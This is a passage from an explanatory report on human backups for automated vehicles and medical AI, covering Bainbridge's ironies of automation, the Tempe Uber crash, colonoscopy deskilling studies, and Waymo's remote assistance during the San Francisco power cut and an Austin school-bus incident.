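When the available time is uncertain, the car can slow down while it asks for help. Suppose it brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, during the 10-second transition period. Its speed falls from 30 to 10 metres per second, and it covers 200 metres instead of 300. If the driver then brakes fully, the total distance is about 208 metres instead of 375. The slower speed also gives the driver more time to look and decide, but the car must warn the traffic behind that it is slowing.

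An emergency manoeuvre can also go wrong if the driver interrupts it. Regulation 157 lets the driver override the system at any time, so a startled driver could release the brakes or steer into another lane while the car is avoiding a collision. A car that has to act at once should therefore make clear that it is already braking, and ask the driver to take over only after the immediate danger has passed.

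## What a person needs to be a working backup

A person is a working backup only if they are paying attention, have practised the skill, know what has failed, have the authority to act and have controls that work. Automation can weaken all five. The conditions must already hold when an alarm sounds, because nobody can create them in the seconds that follow. A driver who gets ten seconds' warning can still fail to take over.

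### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied people running industrial plants from control rooms. She argued that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. The operator monitors the process and takes over when something goes wrong.

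An operator who only watches a process gets no practice at controlling it. After months of this, a skilled operator may perform like an unskilled one, overshooting a new setting and correcting repeatedly instead of reaching it smoothly with a few actions. Yet operators usually have to take over when the process is behaving abnormally and controlling it takes more skill than usual.

Knowledge fades in the same way, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, and that the next generation of operators would never have those skills.

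Better automation makes this problem worse. Suppose a driver has to take over from an automated car once a week, and engineers then make the car 100 times more reliable. The driver now takes over about once every two years. The car is still safer overall unless the driver has become 100 times more likely to fail at each takeover, but each takeover is more dangerous. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

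She also thought that checking a computer's decisions could be impossible. If a plant uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough, its operator cannot reliably tell which of the computer's decisions are wrong. This is less of a problem for an attentive driver, who can usually see a lorry that the car has missed, than for a doctor checking a program that finds things doctors overlook.

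Bainbridge based her argument on earlier studies of operators and on reasoning, not on an experiment of her own. She wrote about conventional control systems, but her argument does not depend on how the automation works.

### Attention and the Tempe crash

Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. A test driver in a self-driving car does this kind of job for hours at a time.

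On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any pedestrian crossing. A Volvo carrying Uber's experimental driving system was approaching at about 44 miles per hour (71 km/h). Its operator sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to watch the road and intervene in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

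| Time before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 s | Classified her by lidar as an unknown, stationary object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Still looking down |
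| 2.6 s | Classified her as a bicycle, which it soon expected to continue along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 s | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 s | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and held back braking | Looked up about 1 s before impact |
| 0.2 s | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
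| 0.02 s | Handed over control | Turned the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the car had hit Herzberg, who died.

The software normally used an object's earlier positions to predict its path. But whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded those positions and treated the object as new. It therefore tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds without predicting that she would walk in front of the car. Its designers also hadn't accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

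The delay in braking was deliberate. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking, the software waited one second. It used that second to check whether the hazard was real and to let the operator take over, but it gave her no alert. It then braked hard only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently.

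By simple arithmetic, braking at 7 metres per second squared from the moment the software recognised the emergency would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 28 km/h. Even without the delay, the software could not have slowed the vehicle that much, because it also limited how quickly the braking force could increase.

The design worked only if the operator was already watching. An alert at the start of the one-second delay would have given her 1.2 seconds to react, less than half the average takeover time in the experiments. The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber switched them off whenever Uber's own system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system would have warned the operator 2.5 seconds before impact. Its braking alone would have avoided the collision in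 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, though the simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

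About 19 minutes before the crash, the system had alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. So she could respond to an alarm, at least on that occasion, but the system's designers were relying on her to notice hazards without one.

The investigators attributed her distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. She had completed the test route 73 times in automated mode. She was also deliberately breaking company rules by watching a show, so complacency is only part of the explanation. But Uber had caught 18 other operators using phones in the 11 months to February 2018, even though its supervisors rarely checked the in-car videos.

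### Skill and the colonoscopy studies

A person who stays attentive may still lose some of the skill they need. This loss can be measured in colonoscopy, where a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen, but if it is unavailable, the doctor must find them unaided.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

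Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 unaided examinations (22.4 per cent), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall in detection. The two periods covered different seasons and somewhat different patients. The later patients were slightly younger, which would tend to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would tend to raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower. They could not adjust for differences they had not recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases.

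The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. Doctors found six cancers before and eight after, too few for a useful comparison. The study is therefore evidence that doctors missed more adenomas, but it does not show that this harmed patients.

A fall within three months is also surprisingly fast for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience, especially since they still worked without AI on some days. They may have become less watchful rather than less able. Scientific American quotes the researchers as suggesting that regular use of AI can make doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If that is the cause, restoring their attention might help more than extra practice.

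*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of this kind of loss and treats the Polish result as an early signal. A larger trial in Norway has since found no such effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. They counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

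| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with anything from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of detection to a 12 per cent rise, so a small loss remains possible. The AI had not helped these doctors find more polyps, so they may have had little reason to rely on it. The result for the less experienced doctors is less certain because three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

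AI might even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better on their own, but the study covered only six doctors and relied on existing records. The Polish study is a reason to test people's unaided performance regularly, but together these studies do not establish that using AI generally destroys skill.

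### Information about what failed

A person who controls a process by hand knows roughly what it is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. A driver who is reading when an automated car hands back control has to build the same kind of understanding in seconds.

Automation can also hide a fault while it grows. If a tyre is slowly losing air and the car pulls to the left, automated steering can compensate by turning to the right. Nobody in the car notices until the steering reaches its limit and the driver has to take over a car that is already hard to control. Bainbridge therefore recommended that automatic systems monitor for unusual corrections and fail obviously.

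In Tempe, the tablet beside the operator showed the route and the car's movement. The software had changed its classification of the object ahead several times, a sign of trouble, but raised no alarm. Displaying every change would have drawn the operator's eyes away from the road. A short spoken warning such as "obstacle ahead" would have been more useful, if it did not sound for every harmless change.

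### Authority and working controls

A person who sees a problem may still hesitate because they are not sure they should intervene. Uber expected its operators to take over only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the software misclassified an object or made another error. This probably gave the company more data about its software, but it also encouraged operators to wait. In an emergency that lasts two seconds, an operator who waits to be certain may have no time left to act.

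Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual control. Operators who do this keep their skills and confidence, but lose both if the company forbids it. A person with clear authority can intervene on reasonable suspicion without having to prove afterwards that disaster was certain.

The controls must also work in the conditions that the automation leaves behind. They did in Tempe, where the operator could take over by steering, braking or pressing a knob. On an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in March 2019, a faulty sensor caused conventional software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The pilots switched off the electric motor that the software was using, which left them only a hand-turned wheel to adjust the tail. The first officer reported that the wheel did not work, probably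 because the air pressed too hard on the tail at that speed.

### What the remedies have been shown to do

Remedies that sound sensible don't always make people better at handling a failure. The strongest evidence is about warnings and practice, and comes from the simulator experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed.

| Remedy | Main condition it supports | Evidence from a real or simulated failure |
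|---|---|---|
| Audible or vibrating warning | Attention | Faster takeovers in simulators |
| Graded warning | Attention and information | No separate test of the gradual increase in those results |
| Practice at taking over | Skill | Faster second takeovers, mostly in simulators |
| Monitoring the driver's gaze | Attention | None in the Tempe investigation |
| Shorter shifts | Attention | None in the Tempe investigation |
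| Regular manual control | Skill | Bainbridge's argument, without a test |
| Displays of the AI's limits | Information | Bainbridge's argument, without a test |

**Warnings.** Drivers responded faster to a request to take over when it used sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal. For planned handovers, such as at the edge of its mapped area, Uber's system used a graded warning, which starts gently and becomes more insistent. It sounded an early alert, then a second one if the operator did not respond, and slowed the car. It had nothing similar for the emergency in Tempe, which was too short for several stages.

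After the Tempe crash, Uber installed a camera that sounds a chime when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. If the chime had sounded after three seconds, the operator in Tempe would have heard it about three seconds before the impact. She would also have heard it during six or seven long glances in the preceding minutes, and a supervisor might have stopped her trip. The NTSB concluded that monitoring and a second operator began to address the problem, but it reported no test of how well either works during a failure. A camera also can't show whether someone whose eyes are on the road is thinking about it.

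Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one less than five months before the crash, while companies such as Cruise still used two, according to Fortune (2019). Uber's second operator had mainly recorded events on a laptop and could not drive the car from the passenger seat, but might still have objected to the other operator watching a television show. When Uber resumed testing, it restored the second operator and asked that person to watch the road as well.

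**Shorter shifts.** After the Tempe crash, Uber cut its driving limit from ten hours to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a compulsory break after two. This should reduce tiredness, but two hours is still much longer than the half hour for which Bainbridge says people can keep up a monotonous watch. The new limit would not have prevented the Tempe crash, because the operator had spent only 39 minutes on public roads and showed no sign of fatigue.

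**Manual practice.** Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. For a driver, this could mean driving part of every trip by hand. That keeps steering and braking familiar, but it gives no practice in suddenly taking over from the automation. People take over faster after practising takeovers, but the second attempts in Zhang and colleagues' review often came soon after the first, so the results do not show how long the benefit lasts.

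**Simulator training.** Operators can safely rehearse dangerous events in a simulator. Bainbridge thought a simple simulator could teach how a process behaves, but that operators needed a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that its designers have not imagined, so she recommended teaching general strategies rather than specific responses. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) similarly argues that engineers treat variation in how people work as a defect, although training and procedures depend on people's ability to adapt. An operator who has learned only to follow set procedures is a poor backup, because those procedures and the automated system can both fail in situations that nobody planned for.

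A display can show the range the automation should stay within, which makes departures easy to see. But Bainbridge pointed out that people will not watch the display if failures are rare. A computer that can calculate the correct range can also detect departures and sound an alarm, so a display is more useful for explaining an alarm than for replacing one.

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution for lost skill in colonoscopy.

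### Removing the person from the car

If people make poor backups, a company can design a vehicle that does not need one on board. Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, chose this approach after lending automated cars to employees for their commutes in 2012. The employees had promised to watch the road, and cameras recorded them. Google later described one who, while travelling at 65 miles per hour (105 km/h), turned round to search the back seat for a phone charger. Waymo's chief executive said in 2017 that others had put on make-up or fallen asleep, and that people who had lost track of the traffic found it hard to take over.

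Google gave up on a motorway system that would hand control back to the driver and worked towards cars that would handle every failure themselves. In 2014 it presented a prototype without a steering wheel or pedals. The company published its observations of employees as anecdotes, without counting how often they were distracted or how many failures they caught. However, the observations agree with what investigators later found in Tempe, and the employees were distracted even though they knew they were on camera.

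The policy stops designers from lowering a safety requirement by assuming that a driver will react. They have to provide enough spare steering, braking, power and sensing for the vehicle to reach a safe state. This makes the vehicle more expensive and usually restricts where it can operate. It also delays the benefits of automation for people who live or travel outside those areas.

A driverless car also has nobody on board who can correct a failure that the car does not detect. When Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026, an attentive driver could have seen the cones and braked, but passengers could not. Lu Guanggu, stranded in a driverless taxi on Wuhan's ring road, could open the doors but could not drive to the roadside. Remote staff can take on some of the driver's role, but they depend on a connection and see less than a person in the car.

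No study has compared the two policies with the same cars on the same roads, so the choice depends on the stage of development and on who the backup is. An experimental system fails often enough to need a trained person at the wheel. After California barred its driverless cars from freeways, Waymo itself continued to test there with specialists in the driver's seat. A commuter who bought a car to stop driving is a much weaker backup. The case for removing the human backup is stronger for a mature system that seldom fails, provided the car can reach a safe state without help.

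### Who is responsible

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. It also listed where Herzberg crossed and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing factors. The board investigates accidents to prevent others and does not determine legal liability.

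Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

The operator was partly responsible, because she could have put the phone away. But Uber had decided to delay the braking without an alert, switch off the Volvo's collision warning and remove the second operator, and only Uber could have changed those decisions. Blaming the operator alone would leave the next one working under the same conditions. An organisation that relies on a person as its backup should therefore be responsible for the conditions that the person cannot control, and for checking the ones that they can.

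Regulators can make the same mistake as companies. From March 2018, Arizona required anyone testing a car with nobody inside to state in writing that the car could reach a minimal risk condition. A company that put a person in the driver's seat did not have to submit this statement. The state in effect accepted the person's presence as the safeguard, without setting specific requirements for that person's training, supervision or working hours.

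At the federal level, companies could choose whether to send NHTSA a description of their safety measures. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 had done so, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. The board recommended that NHTSA require these reports from companies testing on public roads, as NHTSA (2020) described in its reply. A compulsory report would help only if somebody assessed it and asked for evidence that the human backup could do the job.

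Britain's Automated Vehicles Act gives a user-in-charge more protection, but only until the transition period ends. Fair treatment therefore depends on the evidence regulators demand before they approve the period's length and warnings. Tests should include people who are out of practice, busy with something else and not expecting a failure.

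## Remote assistance and the limits of shared human backup

A driverless taxi has no driver to respond to a transition demand. Its human backup works in an office, sometimes on another continent, and serves many cars in turn, so they may be busy when a car needs help. They can do a lot for a car that has stopped safely and cannot work out how to continue, but little for one that is about to crash.

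### Advice and direct control

In remote assistance, a distant person gives information or advice to a car that continues to drive itself. In remote driving, the person directly controls the car's motion over the network. If a fallen branch blocks a lane, a remote assistant can confirm that it is a branch and suggest a way around it, which the car takes if its own sensors show that the path is clear. A remote driver would have to steer around the branch and watch for oncoming cyclists.

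In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. He published their replies, including those from Waymo and from Aurora (2026), which develops driverless lorries. According to Waymo's letter, its assistants do not watch the cars continuously. The driving software sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, and an available assistant answers and then returns to a common pool. The tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a way around an obstacle. Waymo says the car gets an answer within "a matter of seconds" on average.

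Remote assistance is too slow to prevent an imminent collision. Waymo gives a typical network delay of 150 milliseconds in each direction for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines, so the network alone takes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds for a round trip. The car in the earlier braking example had only 0.8 seconds before it had to brake. An assistant who was helping another car a moment ago cannot take in a new scene in the half-second or less that remains. Waymo accepts this and leaves collision avoidance entirely to the car. A car also does not request help with a failure it has not detected.

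Remote driving needs a faster connection than remote assistance, because the car moves while the commands travel. Suppose the network adds half a second of delay in total and an operator who is already watching takes one second to react. At 108 km/h, the car covers 45 metres before the command takes effect. At 10 miles per hour (16 km/h) it covers about 7 metres, and at 2 miles per hour (3 km/h) about 1.3 metres. Remote driving is therefore much easier to justify at walking pace.

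### What the companies disclosed

The table combines figures from the companies' letters with further figures they gave Senator Edward J. Markey's staff, which his office published in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Some of the delays are averages and others are worst cases, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Company | Where the assistants work | Network delay | What they may do |
|---|---|---|---|
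| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | Give information and advice |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | Suggest or approve driving choices |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Approve the car's plan or suggest a path |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | Give limited, structured input |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not disclosed | Give advice, change the car's path and, rarely, drive it |
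| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | Give advice and, in rare cases, prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road |
| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 ms | Assess the scene or suggest a path |

Tesla is the only one of the seven that describes direct remote driving as part of its service. Its operators may take control only if every other option has failed and the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less. The software then limits the speed to 10 miles per hour. According to Tesla's letter, this lets the company move a badly placed car without waiting for a firefighter or its own field staff.

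Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained employee can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour and at fixed steering angles until it is out of the lane. Waymo does not count this as remote driving, although a person starts the movement. As of February 2026, the company had never used the tool outside training.

Waymo was also the only company to state how many assistants it has on duty. It has about 70 at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Such a small team can work because each exchange is short and because, according to Waymo, the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an assistant answers.

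All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. According to Futurism, Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University who has advised the American road-safety regulator, thinks frequent requests would reveal how limited the systems are. Waymo replies that the raw number means little, since a car may send a request even when it could confidently proceed. The number may be a poor measure of how capable the cars are, but it still matters for staffing, because every request that waits for an answer takes up an assistant's time. Without knowing how many requests they handle, nobody outside the companies can judge whether 70 people are enough.

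Markey's report focuses on location and criticises Waymo for employing half of its assistants in the Philippines. Those assistants must hold a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. The extra signal delay of a tenth of a second each way matters little when the car is stopped. Unfamiliarity with local road rules could matter more, although Waymo says it trains these assistants in the rules and gives the most complex tasks to staff in the United States.

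### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The city's traffic lights went out over a wide area. Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates commercial passenger services:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From about noon | Waymo's cars meet the first dark traffic lights and cross without notable problems |
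| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts to recall some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests to remote assistants rise far above the normal level, and answers take longer |
| About 5.55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the parking and recall of cars |
| The next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post Waymo published three days later. But in some cases the software sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, and the car waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in earlier, smaller power cuts.

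Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The car eventually drove on by itself after over 96 per cent of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion.

SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which agrees with Waymo's percentage. Its figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis appears to be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.

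The high share of cars that drove on is a poor measure of the harm they did while stopped, because a car that blocked an ambulance and then continued would count among the 96 per cent. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered the emergency services and that one ambulance was delayed for 40 minutes. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the head of San Francisco's emergency department told a city hearing in March 2026 that her staff had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One staff member spent 53 minutes on hold.

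### How a queue of cars forms

Waymo has not published the number of requests that evening, but a hypothetical example shows how quickly a team can fall behind. If 70 assistants support 3,000 cars, as in Waymo's letter, and we assume each answer takes 30 seconds, the assistants can handle 140 requests a minute.

If each car sends one request an hour, 50 arrive every minute and the team is busy just over a third of the time. If each car sends one every 20 minutes, 150 arrive every minute and the queue grows by 10 cars a minute, even though the assistants work as fast as before.

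The queue eventually stops growing because cars waiting for an answer send fewer new requests. Suppose each car drives for an average of T minutes before it needs help and sends no requests while it waits. An overloaded system settles when the cars still driving generate 140 requests a minute. At that point, 140T cars are driving and the other 3,000 − 140T are stopped. The average stop, including the time spent answering the request, lasts 3,000/140 − T minutes.

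| Driving time between requests | Cars stopped at any moment | Average stop |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | About 25 | 30 seconds |
| 20 minutes | 200 | 1.4 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 1,600 | 11 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 2,300 | 16 minutes |

The stopped cars keep the queue within bounds, but they stand in the road while they wait. From the second row to the third, the rate of requests doubles and the number of stopped cars rises eightfold.

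A power cut in one city could overload the whole team. Suppose 829 of the cars are in the area without power and the other 2,171 each send one request an hour as usual. Those 2,171 cars generate about 36 requests a minute, which leaves the assistants time for 104 a minute from the affected area. They reach that limit when each car there asks for help once every eight minutes. If all the cities share one pool of assistants, passengers in Phoenix may then have to wait because of a power cut in San Francisco.

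Real queues can be worse than this calculation suggests. Requests arrive in bursts, so some cars wait even before the team reaches its limit. Waymo assigns each request to an assistant with the right training, so not all 70 can answer every question. Stopped cars also block others, as Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who proposed a stricter minimal risk condition, noticed among robotaxis in San Francisco. He suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car separately. He has also seen companies manage their queues so badly that delays were longer than the staff shortage alone would explain.

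### Why the whole backup failed at once

Cars usually need help for unrelated reasons, such as a badly parked van in Phoenix or a confusing row of cones in Austin. These problems rarely happen at the same time, so a small team can serve a large fleet. During the power cut, hundreds of cars needed help for the same reason on the same evening.

This was a common-cause failure of the human backup. Each assistant may have been able to judge a dark junction, but there were too few assistants to judge every junction in time. As with the paired AI systems described earlier, a backup that handles independent failures well gives little protection against failures with a shared cause. A company could answer 999 in 1,000 requests promptly over a year and still leave a city's streets blocked if most of the late answers came on the same evening.

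The same event can also cut the cars' connection to remote assistants. Smith points out that if the power cut had disabled wireless communications, the cars could not have received any help. A loss of connection may have caused the Wuhan stoppage. An earthquake could knock out the traffic lights, damage the roads and bring down the mobile network within a minute, just as the emergency services need clear streets.

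A shared team is therefore a reliable backup only if the vehicles can manage without it for a time. Aurora requires its lorries to stay safe if no assistant responds, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars can look for a place to pull over when they lose contact, but in San Francisco some of them waited at junctions for answers. According to Smith, a system that just pauses in a traffic lane when a human driver would not arguably belongs at level 3 instead of level 4.

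### What Waymo changed and what critics asked for

Waymo told the commission that an internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. It said staff can now also mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars more information and reduces the number of requests they send. In its blog post, the company promised to improve its emergency procedures and its training for first responders.

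The alert addresses the 55-minute delay between the surge in requests and the suspension of service. The regional marking addresses the overload, and the invented example shows why this is more effective than hiring. If cars needed help every five minutes, doubling the team to 140 would still leave about 1,600 cars stopped. If the marking reduced their requests to one every 20 minutes, 200 cars would be stopped with the original 70 assistants.

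Fewer requests also mean that the cars now have to cross more dark junctions without a human check, which is an improvement only if they handle those junctions safely. Their record on 20 December is encouraging, but Waymo has not said how many of the 7,000 crossings took place without confirmation. The marking helps only with power cuts, and thick smoke or a flood could cause a similar surge of requests about a different problem.

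*Zoox's letter* says the company monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, reduces the number of robotaxis in service, brings in more staff or moves work to another centre. These measures work for any cause of overload, provided the company acts before a queue forms. But a car already carrying a passenger through a dark city still has to finish its trip or find somewhere to stop.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said regulators should require proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail. Cummings called for federal rules on remote operations, including a backup for the remote staff. Both said companies should need additional permits once their fleets exceed a certain size.

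Members of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors doubted that Waymo's promises were sufficient (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026), but William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended the company's performance (Mass Transit, *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*). Tesla used the episode to promote its own US-based support staff (Thubron, *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*). But Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests, so an American team of the same size could have faced the same queue.

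California's Department of Motor Vehicles and Public Utilities Commission said in December 2025 that they were looking into the stoppages. Waymo argued in its filing that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's new rules to address. Neither agency appears to have published a finding on the power cut since then.

### Wrong advice about a school bus

A remote assistant who answers promptly can still be wrong. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so traffic in both directions had to stop. An empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and stopped correctly.

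The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

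The companies told Markey that their cars reject unsafe advice, but he argues in his report that this incident casts doubt on the claim. The claim is more plausible when the car's sensors can detect the danger. If an assistant suggests a path and a cyclist rides into it, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. Waymo has published a video of such a case. In Austin, the car requested help because its software was uncertain about what the bus's signals meant. It had no better source to check the answer against, and the road ahead may have been clear.

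Markey's report also raises the possibility that the assistant had no American licence or that a slow connection was to blame. The assistant's location makes both less likely but rules out neither. The wording of the question the assistant answered may have contributed, because it combined two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The NTSB has not said which the assistant meant, or how clearly the pictures showed the bus.

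A safer design would account for how much harm each mistake could do. If the assistant wrongly answers "Yes", the car stops for perhaps a minute at a signal that isn't there, but after a wrong "No" it may drive towards a child. The car could therefore accept a "Yes" from one person but require a second person to confirm a "No". The second check would help less if a blurred picture misled both people, and it would lengthen the queue in an emergency.

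Wrong advice explains only part of the school-bus problem, possibly a small part. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because they could pass stopped school buses, and said it had updated all of them by mid-November of that year. Most of the incidents now under examination happened after the update. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The published accounts do not show how many of the cars had consulted an assistant.

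### Who decides that a stopped car may continue

After a routine request, the remote assistant supplies a fact or a path, and the car's software decides whether and when to move. In Austin, the car resumed its trip based on a one-word answer from the assistant.

A collision calls for more caution, because somebody may be hurt or trapped. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old crossing the road in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car stopped, and before it moved again a remote assistant called the emergency services. The assistant then directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police, as Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports.

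Waymo's cars do not always need human involvement. An alert about a suspected collision should reach an operator within about a tenth of a second, but the car will pull over whether or not anyone confirms it. This avoids leaving a damaged car in fast traffic while an assistant is busy. But if the software has misjudged what happened, the car could drag a person trapped underneath, as in the Cruise collision. An assistant could rule out a person under the car only if a camera showed that area.

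If neither the software nor an assistant can get a car moving, someone has to go to it. Motional leaves the car in its minimal risk condition and may send field staff. Police officers or firefighters have to move a car when it blocks an emergency route and the company cannot clear it in time, as they did with two Waymo cars during the power cut. They need a simple way to switch off the automated driving and take the controls, and a phone line that someone answers. In San Francisco the line was overloaded at the same time as the assistants. Tesla's remote driving could spare police and firefighters some of this work, but only while the network is working and an operator is free.

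The company usually decides when a whole fleet can resume service, as Waymo did the day after the power cut, but a regulator can take over that decision. California's freeway ban of November 2026 remains in force until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problems, according to Kelety (2026) in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. The school-bus recall is a good reason to require such evidence, because Waymo considered its repair complete before most of the incidents happened.

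### Rules for remote operators

The United States has no general federal standard for remote assistance. Markey's report found no federal limit on network delay and no research that establishes a safe limit, although it cites a study suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. NHTSA can set conditions in individual cases, as it did when it gave Zoox an exemption that expressly permits remote guidance and requires training and reporting.

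Voluntary guidance fills part of the gap. In 2023 an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, published a best practice that distinguishes assistance from driving and covers the training of assistants. Aurora says it follows the document. Waymo says the certification company TÜV SÜD audited its programme against the best practice in 2025. The auditors examined training and daily operations, but a power cut overwhelmed the programme that December, so compliance with good everyday practice evidently does not prove that a team can handle a surge.

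California regulates remote assistance in more detail. Zoox cites state training requirements for its assistants, and Nuro says the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) reviews its California-based assistants and adds them to the company's permits. The Public Utilities Commission requires companies to report stops of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. In December 2025 the DMV was also drafting standards for the safety, accountability and responsiveness of remote drivers.

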